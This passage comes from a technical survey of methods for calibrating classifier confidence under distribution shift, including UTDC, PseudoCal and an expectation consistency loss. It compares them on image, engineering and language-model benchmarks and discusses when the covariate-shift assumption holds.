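The alternative is unsupervised target domain calibration (UTDC), which Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, introduced. It has four steps:

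1. Estimate the classifier's overall accuracy on the target without labels.
2. Sort the held-out source examples by confidence, divide them into equal groups and compute the accuracy of each group.
3. Multiply every group's accuracy by the ratio of the estimated target accuracy to the source accuracy.
4. Divide the target inputs into equal groups in the same way, and choose the T that brings each group's mean confidence closest to the corresponding scaled accuracy.

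If the source accuracy is 90% and the estimated target accuracy is 75%, the ratio is 5/6. For the group of most confident predictions, the method then scales an accuracy of 98% on the source down to an estimated 82% on the target. If those predictions are still right 98% of the time on the target, the method sets their confidence too low.

The first step, estimating accuracy on the target data, is the hardest. One estimator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. It then takes the share of target predictions above the same threshold as the target accuracy. This works if confidence drops when accuracy does, but it would fail on the A/B scans, where confidence is the same at both hospitals. Penso and Goldberger mostly use another estimator, which makes 50 altered copies of the source image set by cropping, blurring and similar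 changes. It measures each copy's distance from the original set and fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from this distance. The line fitted to these artificial shifts must also hold for a real one.

The thesis measures calibration with an adaptive ECE, whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. The table averages its results over three adversarial adaptation methods. DomainNet contains images in several styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. "True accuracy" means UTDC with the real target accuracy in place of the estimate:

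| Dataset | No calibration | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 28.4% | 15.3% | 23.2% | 25.7% | 8.7% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| VisDA-2017 | 31.6% | 22.9% | 23.3% | 38.7% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| DomainNet | 16.7% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 24.4% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

(The thesis prints an average of 34.3% for the source temperature on VisDA, but the three results behind it average 22.9%.)

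UTDC did far better here than the weighted methods, which on average were worse than a plain source temperature on every dataset. But other researchers obtained much better results from TransCal, including on VisDA, so Penso's conclusion that earlier methods don't work at all is too strong.

### PseudoCal

*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) fits the temperature on artificial labelled examples made from the target inputs alone. Using the model's own predictions as the labels would not work, because the set would then contain no errors and the fit would push every confidence to 1. The published version, *Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), tests this on nine adaptation tasks. The resulting ECEs ranged from 19.3% to 65.7%, and each was almost exactly the classifier's error rate, as expected if every confidence were 1.

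PseudoCal therefore creates examples that the model can get wrong. It takes two target images that the model labels differently and blends them pixel by pixel, with 65% of the first and 35% of the second. The blend gets the model's label for the first image. Developers run the model on many of these blends, count a prediction as right if it matches the assigned label, and fit a temperature in the usual way. They need no source data or additional training.

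Hu and colleagues motivate this by splitting the log loss into a part from right predictions and a part from wrong ones, which pull the temperature in opposite directions. In the 2024 paper, they conclude that two datasets with the same numbers of right and wrong predictions should have similar temperatures. But the best temperature also depends on confidence. If 75% of predictions are right, it is 2 when every confidence is 0.90 and about 4.2 when every confidence is 0.99. They state the condition better in the 2023 version, which requires the blends to have a joint distribution of accuracy and confidence similar to that of the real target images.

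### When blended images imitate real errors

Suppose that there are two labels and that the gap between their logits changes linearly from one image to the other. If the first image has a gap of m₁ in favour of its label and the second has a gap of m₂ in favour of the other label, the blend has a gap of

0.65m₁ − 0.35m₂

in favour of the first image's label. The prediction counts as right if m₁ is more than about 0.54 times m₂. With m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 1 the gap is 1.6, and the prediction is right with confidence 0.83. With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 3 it is −0.4, and the prediction is wrong with confidence 0.60.

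The artificial errors come mainly from images near the decision boundary. They resemble the real errors if those are also near the boundary, an assumption researchers call the cluster assumption. The A/B scans violate it. Every gap is log 9 ≈ 2.20, so every blend favours its assigned label by 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.66. PseudoCal therefore counts every prediction as right, and would make the model certain at a hospital where a quarter of its predictions are wrong.

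The share of blends that count as right also depends on the blending ratio. In the two-label example, a ratio just above one half makes about half of the blends count as right, because swapping the images changes the assigned label but hardly changes the blend. With a ratio near 1, all of them count as right. For any real accuracy between 50% and 100%, some ratio in between reproduces it, but finding that ratio would require target labels. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best and used 0.65 throughout.

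That one setting worked surprisingly well. The table gives the average ECE over six adaptation methods, with target accuracies between 46% and 92%:

| Dataset | No calibration | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Ensemble | PseudoCal | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 17.0% | 9.5% | 17.1% | 10.3% | 13.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Office-31 | 11.3% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
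| VisDA-2017 | 16.2% | 12.7% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| DomainNet | 12.6% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 17.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

PseudoCal had the lowest average ECE of the label-free methods on all four datasets, and also when the target lacked some of the source's classes. In the same study, TransCal's ECE on VisDA was 7.2%, compared with 38.7% in Penso's thesis. The two studies used different adaptation methods, but the results differed widely even for closely related ones, with an ECE of 4.1% for CDAN in the first study and 36.7% for CDAN with an added entropy term in the thesis. A calibration method's advantage over others can evidently depend heavily on how the classifier was trained.

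PseudoCal fails when the model has learned little about the target. Hu and colleagues applied it to one network at different stages of adaptation. At 11% accuracy on target images, PseudoCal raised the ECE from 7.7% to 34.9%. At 37% accuracy it lowered the ECE from 11.7% to 6.0%, and at 49% it lowered the ECE from 22.3% to 3.7%.

PseudoCal can also fail for reasons other than low accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch, it cut the ECE of a network adapted with SHOT, which classified 34% of sketches correctly, from 34.7% to 8.4%. For a network adapted with DINE, which was 22% accurate, it cut the ECE only from 58.9% to 47.8%, whereas calibrating with target labels would have reduced it to 5.9%. DINE trains on blended images, so its network may handle blends better than real sketches, and PseudoCal's artificial errors would then be too rare.

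In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, PseudoCal reduced the ECE of one street-scene model from 23.1% to 16.0%, but for another a source temperature did better. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shift can vary between regions of an image. It uses a small network that takes the image and the logits and returns a temperature for each pixel. To train this network, they soften the model's predicted labels with these temperatures, train a copy of the model on the softened labels for one step, and adjust the temperatures according to the copy's loss on mixed source and target images.

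Their justification is that training on a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities is, on average, as good as training on its most likely labels. Their equation holds for labels drawn at random from the correct probabilities, but not for the most likely label. If the correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the network outputs exactly those, the loss is 0.36 with the most likely label and 0.61 with the probabilities. A difference between the two kinds of training is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

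### The expectation consistency loss

PseudoCal and UTDC change one temperature. Dong and colleagues instead add a penalty to the classifier's training, derived from their theorem. For top-label calibration, it works as follows:

1. Attach an extra output layer, or head, to the network's features. Train it on labelled source examples to estimate the probability that the classifier's prediction is right, keeping the features fixed, and calibrate it on the source.
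2. Compute the classifier's confidence on source and target inputs, and assign each input to bins of confidence. The assignment is gradual: an input belongs mostly to the nearest bin and slightly to its neighbours, which keeps the loss differentiable.
3. In each bin, average the head's estimates over the source inputs and, separately, over the target inputs.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, weight it by the bin's share of the target, and add up the bins.
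5. Train the classifier on the sum of its ordinary label loss and this penalty, scaled so that the two have similar size.

For class-wise or canonical calibration, the head estimates label probabilities instead, and the bins depend on one label's probability or on the full list.

In the A/B example, a good head gives 0.95 to A scans and 0.70 to B scans. In the bin at confidence 0.90, the source average is 0.90 and the target average is 0.75, so the penalty is 0.15. The classifier can remove the penalty by giving A and B different confidences, because each bin then contains only one type and its two averages agree. The ordinary label loss pushes these confidences towards 0.95 and 0.70, which no single temperature could produce.

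The penalty can also vanish for a bad reason. The head uses the classifier's features, so if training makes the features of A and B identical, the head gives 0.90 to both and both averages are 0.90. The label loss discourages this merging only as far as it harms predictions on the source.

Even if the two averages in a bin are equal over the whole dataset, they differ by chance in a batch of 100 images, so their absolute difference is positive. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for each bin and pull the head's estimates towards these averages. In most of their tests, this was more stable than computing the penalty separately for each batch.

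They also prove that estimating the penalty to within ε takes on the order of B/ε² examples, where B is the number of bins. This result does not involve a density ratio. The source needs enough examples at each confidence level that occurs in the target, but it doesn't need examples of every kind of target input. However, the proof treats the head's outputs as the true probabilities, so it leaves out the method's main source of error.

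### The head must extrapolate too

Let e(x) be the head's error at input x, meaning its estimate minus the true probability that the prediction is right. The measured difference between the source and target averages in a bin equals the true difference plus

E_p[e | c] − E_q[e | c].

Developers can check the first average against source labels. The second differs from it by Cov(w, e | c)/E(w | c), which follows from the covariance formula in the section on overconfidence with e in place of the accuracy a. The penalty is therefore misleading if the head makes its errors on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. Importance weights still determine how much a given error matters, even though they no longer appear in the computation.

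Suppose the first hospital has only A scans. The head learns that 95% of predictions are right and may well give 0.95 to B scans too. Both averages are then 0.95, so the penalty is zero. If the classifier gives all scans a confidence of 0.95, its ECE at the second hospital is 20%. The two-worlds argument applies to this method as well as to weighting, because the head has no labels for B scans.

When coverage is thin rather than absent, avoiding weights does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. If 10 of the first hospital's 1,000 scans are of type B and the head learns the accuracy on B from those 10 alone, the estimate for B has a standard error of about 14.5 points. Because B scans make up 80% of the target, the estimated target accuracy has a standard error of 11.6 points, the same as with full importance weights. The estimate is more precise only if the head can also use A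 scans to estimate accuracy on B, which again depends on an assumption about how accuracy varies between the two types.

For canonical calibration, the head also has the same structure as the classifier's output layer and learns the same labels from the same features. If it reproduced the classifier's probabilities, the averages in every bin would agree and the penalty would correct nothing. Calibrating the head separately on the source can make its probabilities differ from the classifier's, but it provides no information about inputs absent from the source.

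### The comparison on digits

Dong and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, using two collections as the source and the third as the target each time. The table shows the ECE for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, averaged over ten runs. "Robust method" is the classifier of Wang, Liu and colleagues that scales its logits by an estimated density ratio:

| Target | No calibration | Source temperature | TransCal | Robust method | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | Target labels |
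|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| USPS | 22.9% | 22.7% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | 61.9% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 23.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

On the two handwritten targets, PseudoCal and the new loss both removed around two thirds of the error, while TransCal barely changed it. The new loss did slightly better than PseudoCal on MNIST, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Using the new loss also means retraining the classifier, which raised or lowered accuracy by about one point, whereas PseudoCal doesn't change any predicted labels.

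The ranking changes on SVHN's house numbers. PseudoCal removed less than a sixth of the calibration error. If the raw error of 61.9% is all overconfidence, the network was right on at most 38% of the photographs, so its mistakes probably weren't confined to a narrow region near the boundary. The robust method, which doesn't rely on the network having learned anything about the target, came close to the new loss.

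Even the best results on SVHN are poor. With a larger network, DenseNet40, the new loss reached an ECE of 38.4%, the robust method 42.0% and PseudoCal 64.7%. The network's raw ECE was 80.8%, which implies an accuracy of at most 19% if it was overconfident throughout. In that case, all three methods were worse calibrated than giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 regardless of the image, which would have an ECE of 10% or less.

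The new loss did better on other images. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it had the lowest ECE of the label-free methods in all 12 combinations of target and network, but in eight of them its lead over the next best method was smaller than the spread between runs. For the vision transformer whose ECE rose to 55.8% on ImageNet sketches, the new loss reduced ECE to 12.9%, compared with 15.7% for PseudoCal, 27.1% for the robust method and 32.7% for TransCal.

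### The gap that remains

Calibration with target labels still did much better, with an ECE of 0.3% against 8.5% on MNIST and 1.5% against 12.9% on the sketches. In Penso's results on VisDA, giving UTDC the true target accuracy reduced the calibration error from 7.8% to 2.3%, close to the 2.0% achieved with labels, so nearly all the gap came from not knowing that accuracy. On DomainNet, the true accuracy helped less, reducing the error from 7.2% to 5.8%. Most of the remaining gap to the 1.3% achieved with labels came from assuming that accuracy falls by the same ratio at every confidence.

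A method that matches average confidence to an estimated accuracy has an ECE at least as large as the error in that estimate, because the ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. An estimate that is 5 points too high therefore gives an ECE of at least 5%. The estimator based on altered copies was off by an average of 3.3 points on Office-Home, 5.0 on VisDA and 3.1 on DomainNet.

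A small labelled target sample would estimate accuracy just as precisely. The accuracy measured on n random target examples has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error. Around 145 labels would match the estimator on Office-Home, 65 on VisDA and 165 on DomainNet. Developers also know in advance how large the sampling error is likely to be, but they don't know this for a label-free estimate, which was far too high on one of Bahi's graphs. A hospital that can confirm about a hundred diagnoses soon after installing a model may gain more from them than from choosing between these methods.

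## Whether the shifts met in practice fit the assumption

Every method that uses source labels assumes that the same input has the same label probabilities in source and target. Importance weighting also needs overlap. Researchers can guarantee both conditions when they create the shift themselves, but when they train on one dataset and test on another, they usually just assume the conditions hold.

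### Shifts made by biased sampling

Sampling from a labelled dataset creates a covariate shift if the probability of keeping an example, b(x), depends only on its input. The kept examples have a density proportional to b(x) p(x) P(y | x). Dividing by the density of the kept inputs leaves P(y | x), so the relation between inputs and labels does not change. *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, uses b(x) = exp(−τ‖x − μ‖) with a randomly chosen centre μ. Examples far from μ become rarer, but every input keeps some chance of selection, so overlap also holds.

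Several tests described earlier are of this kind, including the aircraft-wing test of weighted conformal prediction. Pampari and Ermon's test with resampled classes comes close, because nearly every image has one clear label.

The guarantee fails if selection depends on a variable that is not among the model's inputs. Suppose a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers of the same age, and the model receives only age. If 20% of the first hospital's patients smoke, the risk at that age is 14%. If 60% of the second hospital's patients smoke, the risk is 22%. This would be a covariate shift if the inputs were age and smoking, but it is not one when age is the only input, because the risk at a given age differs between the hospitals.

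### Changes of dataset

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and applied to cartoons. The example counts as covariate shift under the causal test of Castro and colleagues only if people assign the labels by looking at the pictures.

Researchers often classify a benchmark by its inputs alone. *Any-Shift Prompting for Generalization over Distributions* (2024) uses Office-Home and similar collections to test covariate shift because their images differ, but this difference shows only that p(x) ≠ q(x). *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) counts corrupted digits, altered film reviews and Android apps from later years as covariate shifts. But the same app features may mean something different in later years.

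The common tests satisfy the two conditions to very different degrees:

| Test | Same label probability at the same input? | Do the inputs overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sampling on the inputs | Yes, by construction | Yes, if every input can be selected |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | Nearly, as a clear digit has one label | Hardly |
| Office photographs from different sources | Nearly, if the object is clear | Little |
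| Corrupted images | Only while the label stays recoverable | Little, unless the source has the same defects |
| A new hospital | Doubtful | Partly |

For digits and office photographs, the assumption about labels is hard to violate because it applies only to inputs that occur in both datasets, and almost none do. Calling such a shift a covariate shift is harmless, but with so little overlap, importance weighting has few useful source examples. When Park and colleagues used MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, nearly all the source images had weights close to zero.

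As with Bahi's noisy graphs, corruption can change the relation between inputs and labels as well as the inputs themselves. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a measurement is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +1 for the first label or −1 for the second. At a reading of 1, the probability of the first label is 0.88. If a worse sensor adds noise with variance 1, the probability at the same reading falls to 0.73. A model that correctly learned 0.88 from the original sensor would then be overconfident by 15 percentage points.

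*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) states that shifts in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in the relation between inputs and labels are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Hospital records are tabular data of this kind, and the smoking example shows one way they can break the assumption.

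Evidence from repeated experiments supports this worry. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined two projects in which many sites ran the same studies. Even under these controlled conditions, prediction intervals that adjusted for the observed differences between participants did not reach their intended coverage. The paper proposes using the size of the observed covariate shift to bound the unobserved change in how the outcome depends on the covariates. This could also help with hospitals, but only if larger covariate shifts there tend to come with larger changes in that dependence.

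*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a weaker assumption, which allows covariate shift and label shift to occur one after the other. It notes criticism that neither shift alone is enough for common adaptation tasks. For example, a new hospital might have older patients and also a different rate of disease among patients of the same age.

### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* tests calibration on corrupted satellite images. The researchers froze 16 pretrained image networks and trained a linear classifier on each network's features for four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths. They describe these corruptions as covariate shifts only to the extent that the label can still be recovered.

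Heavy cloud makes that condition harder to meet. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Once cloud hides the ground completely, the image contains no information about the label, and any confidence above the frequency of the most common class is too high.

The researchers fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, which gave no indication that confidence had to fall under cloud. At the third strength of cloud, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the ECE was 0.251 with scaling and 0.241 without it.

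The Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether it is worth using depends on how often images are cloudy. Ensembles helped somewhat at the third shift strength but could hurt at the fifth.

The satellite networks may be overconfident because their features change too little when images are corrupted. The similarity between their features for clear and corrupted images was about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the other networks. About 14% of their predictions combined a large change in features with high confidence and a wrong label, compared with 6% for the other networks. The evidence is only correlational, and one satellite network, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features also changed little. Still, this could be a problem for methods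 that compute weights on learned features, because a discriminator may miss the shift if the features barely respond to cloud.

### Engineering predictions under graded shift

The satellite study varies the strength of the shift but never ensures overlap. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, built a test in which the assumption holds at one level and fails at the next. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals on seven datasets, such as the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant, at three levels of shift:

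- **No shift:** a random split of the source data.
- **Soft shift:** biased sampling along one variable, such as air temperature. An example enters the source with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5z)), where z is the standardised variable, so the true weight is proportional to exp(1.5z).
- **Hard shift:** on five datasets, the target lies wholly outside the source's range, such as concrete older than any in training. On the other two, the inputs overlap but the relation to the outcome changes.

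Even the soft shift is not always a covariate shift. The sampling depends on the date for an air-quality sensor and on the type of fault for turbofan engines, but neither variable is an input to the model.

One of the 12 methods was weighted conformal prediction, applied to a model that predicts the lower and upper ends of an interval. The table compares it with the same model without weights and with all 11 methods that always return a finite interval. Coverage for the weighted method counts only the cases where it gave a finite interval:

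| Shift | Coverage, 11 methods | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted | Cases the weighted method left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5% |
| Soft | 0.81–0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Hard | 0.40–0.75 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 85% |

Under soft shift, the weights worked as the theory predicts and also raised coverage in the worst subgroup from 0.83 to 0.91. But the method left some cases unanswered, mostly in the three smallest datasets, where an input's weight more often exceeds the limit for a finite interval. More accurate weights would not have reduced their number. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could compute the exact weights, the method left 28% of cases unanswered with them and 26% with estimated ones.

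Under hard shift, the weighted method declined 98% of cases where the target lay outside the source's range, which is the right response. The few answers it gave were not always safe. On concrete, it answered 3% of cases and covered only 67% of them. Where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, the inputs still resembled the source data, so the method answered 63% of the engine cases and 32% of the air-quality cases. It covered 97% and 95% of these, but only by luck, because the guarantee no longer applied.

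The air-quality data show how such a change can go unnoticed. The models trained on sensor readings from before December and predicted carbon monoxide through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and the ageing of the sensor changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading corresponded to. In one run with coverage measured by month, a Gaussian process covered 69–74% of outcomes from December to March, compared with at least 93% of held-out readings from before December.

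The benchmark covers numerical outcomes, and its seven datasets are too few to rank the methods. It is most useful for comparing the types of shift. Weighting worked when the researchers had constructed the shift to satisfy its assumption. Average coverage across the 11 methods was 0.46 under extrapolation and 0.81 when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

### Language models across tasks and languages

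For a language model, the input is a question and the label can be whether the model's answer is right. If each question has one correct answer, the relation between question and label hardly changes between datasets. The problem is lack of overlap, since two datasets seldom share any questions.

The density ratio is also hard to define and estimate for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Almost every text in a dataset occurs only once, so developers cannot estimate its probability by counting. They could fit one language model to the source texts and another to the target texts and divide their probabilities, but small differences multiply along the text. If the log probabilities differ by 0.1 per token on average, the ratio for a 200-token question is exp(20), or about 500 million. Rewording a question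 also changes its probability without making it harder. For a benchmark assembled by hand, it is unclear which population of questions p(x) should describe. Developers therefore compute weights from word counts or learned features, which can lose information about difficulty.

Calibration studies of language models mostly skip the weights and measure how well confidence transfers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. These are the results for the final confidence of a model with 7 billion parameters:

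| Test | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 |

Training on mathematics improved calibration everywhere, but the remaining calibration error was three to ten times as large on the new subjects as on mathematics. The mathematics result looks slightly better than it should, because Finlay and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by its calibration on those same test problems.

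ECE can rise on a new dataset because the questions are harder rather than because of the shift. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its ECE was 6.5% on ARC-Easy and 18.3% on the harder ARC-Challenge. A model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself still had an ECE of 17.2% there, so only about one point of the increase is due to training on ARC-Easy instead.

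The shift mattered more for the paper's own method, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those from an early, better calibrated stage of training. Better calibration on the source leaves more room for a shift to increase the error. The method's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6% after fine-tuning on that dataset and 9.3% after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replaced correctness labels with agreement. They sampled two answers to each question and recorded whether they matched. One version of the method uses these records to recalibrate the model's token probabilities (how likely it found its own words), and another first learns a new confidence score from the model's internal features. The table gives the ECE, averaged over up to nine reasoning models:

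| Fitted on → tested on | Token probabilities, uncorrected | Token probabilities, recalibrated | Learned score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Mathematics, other dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Question answering, same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Question answering, other dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| One group of languages → another | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |

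Recalibrated token probabilities did worse than uncorrected ones when the recalibration was transferred between the two mathematics datasets, though recalibration still helped across groups of languages. Agreement among a model's repeated answers needs no labels, so developers can measure it on the target questions and avoid the transfer. But agreement measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake will look reliable.

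### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot show whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, because any labelling rule is compatible with the same inputs. A domain discriminator can therefore detect only a change in the inputs. The two-worlds argument covered inputs missing from the source, but the same reasoning applies to every input if nothing links target labels to source labels.

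*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) turns this into a lower limit on the size of prediction sets. Suppose a method uses no target labels but guarantees coverage of 1 − α however labels depend on inputs in the target. With K possible labels, its sets must then contain at least (1 − α)K labels on average in the worst case. To see why, let the target labels be uniformly random and independent of the inputs. A set of size m then contains the true label with probability m/K, so coverage of 1 − α requires an average size of at least (1 − α)K. With ten possible diagnoses and 90% coverage, that means an average of at least nine diagnoses per patient. Weighted conformal prediction avoids this limit only by assuming covariate shift, which rules out such random labels.

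Some unlabelled data are linked to the source data. If a hospital scans the same patients on its old and new machines, each pair of scans shares one diagnosis, even if it is unknown. Doula uses such pairs to learn how to translate old scans into new ones, so that the old labels can be used for calibration, but it still needs an assumption about the remaining mismatch.

### Comparing labelled data from both sides

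With labels from both distributions, developers can test whether the relation between input and label has changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) trains two discriminators to tell source from target, one using the input alone and the other using both the input and the label. If covariate shift holds, the label doesn't help tell source from target once the input is known, so two ideal discriminators have the same log loss. The difference between their losses measures how much the relation has changed.

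The shadow meant disease with probability 0.9 at one hospital and 0.5 at another. If both hospitals see it equally often, a discriminator given only the shadow can do no better than chance at telling the hospitals apart, and its best possible log loss is 0.693. Adding the diagnosis lowers that to 0.591, because a patient with the shadow who turns out to be healthy probably comes from the second hospital. The difference of 0.102 shows that the probability of disease given the shadow differs between the hospitals.

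In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, this difference perfectly separated changed label relations from pure covariate shifts. Exchanging models between the datasets and comparing their errors worked less well, since a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the label relation is the same. But the test loses power as the two datasets' inputs become more different. If Iₓ is the information that the inputs alone give about which dataset an example comes from, the difference cannot exceed log 2 − Iₓ. For digits and house numbers this limit is close to zero, so a result of zero would not show whether the label relation had changed. The test also needs many labels. In one experiment, random forests with 1,000 labelled examples per side could handle about 64 input variables, and 12,000 examples per side were needed for 256.

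### What a hundred target labels can do

Checking the model's confidence takes far fewer labels than checking the assumption. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 for each of 100 randomly chosen patients, and it is right on 75. If its confidence were calibrated, the standard error of its accuracy would be √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so the gap of 0.15 is five standard errors. A gap of 0.05 would be less than two standard errors, and 100 labels could not reliably detect it.

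This result shows that the confidence is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because the A/B example produces exactly these numbers under a pure covariate shift. Comparing the target accuracy with the accuracy estimated from the weighted source labels is a more specific check. In the A/B example, that estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.025 from 308 effective labels. The target accuracy, measured on 100 labels, has a standard error of 0.043, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.05. A target accuracy of 0.60 would then be three standard errors too low, which would mean that the label relation changed, the overlap is insufficient or the estimated weights are wrong.

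A hundred labels are too few to measure the ECE in bins. With ten bins of ten patients and an accuracy near 0.75, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 11% by chance. Comparing average confidence with accuracy, or fitting one temperature, uses the labels better.

The labels must also come from a random sample. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who look ill, so the first confirmed diagnoses at a new hospital are a biased sample. Repeated scans of one patient also provide less information than the same number of scans from different patients. Lawal and colleagues found that calibrating on readings from engines already used in training, instead of on separate engines, lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points.

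Zollo and colleagues directly compare using labels with an unsupervised method, although without a shift. With correctness labels for 400 questions, the average ECE was 0.051. The unsupervised method used two sampled answers to each of 400 questions and no labels, and it reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. If an expert needs an hour to grade each answer, sampling 800 model responses may be more practical than labeling 400 answers.

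Under shift, how an unsupervised method compares with fitting a temperature to target labels depends on whether the method's assumption holds. In the A/B example, a temperature fitted to 100 target labels has an average error of about 3.5 points due to sampling. PseudoCal did about as well without any labels on four image collections, but it failed on house numbers. Developers could have found out whether it had worked only by using target labels.

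Lawal and colleagues describe the number of labels needed to restore the coverage of prediction intervals after a change of conditions as an open question. The date of the labels also matters, because a hundred readings from the air-quality sensor in November would have given no warning of conditions in December.
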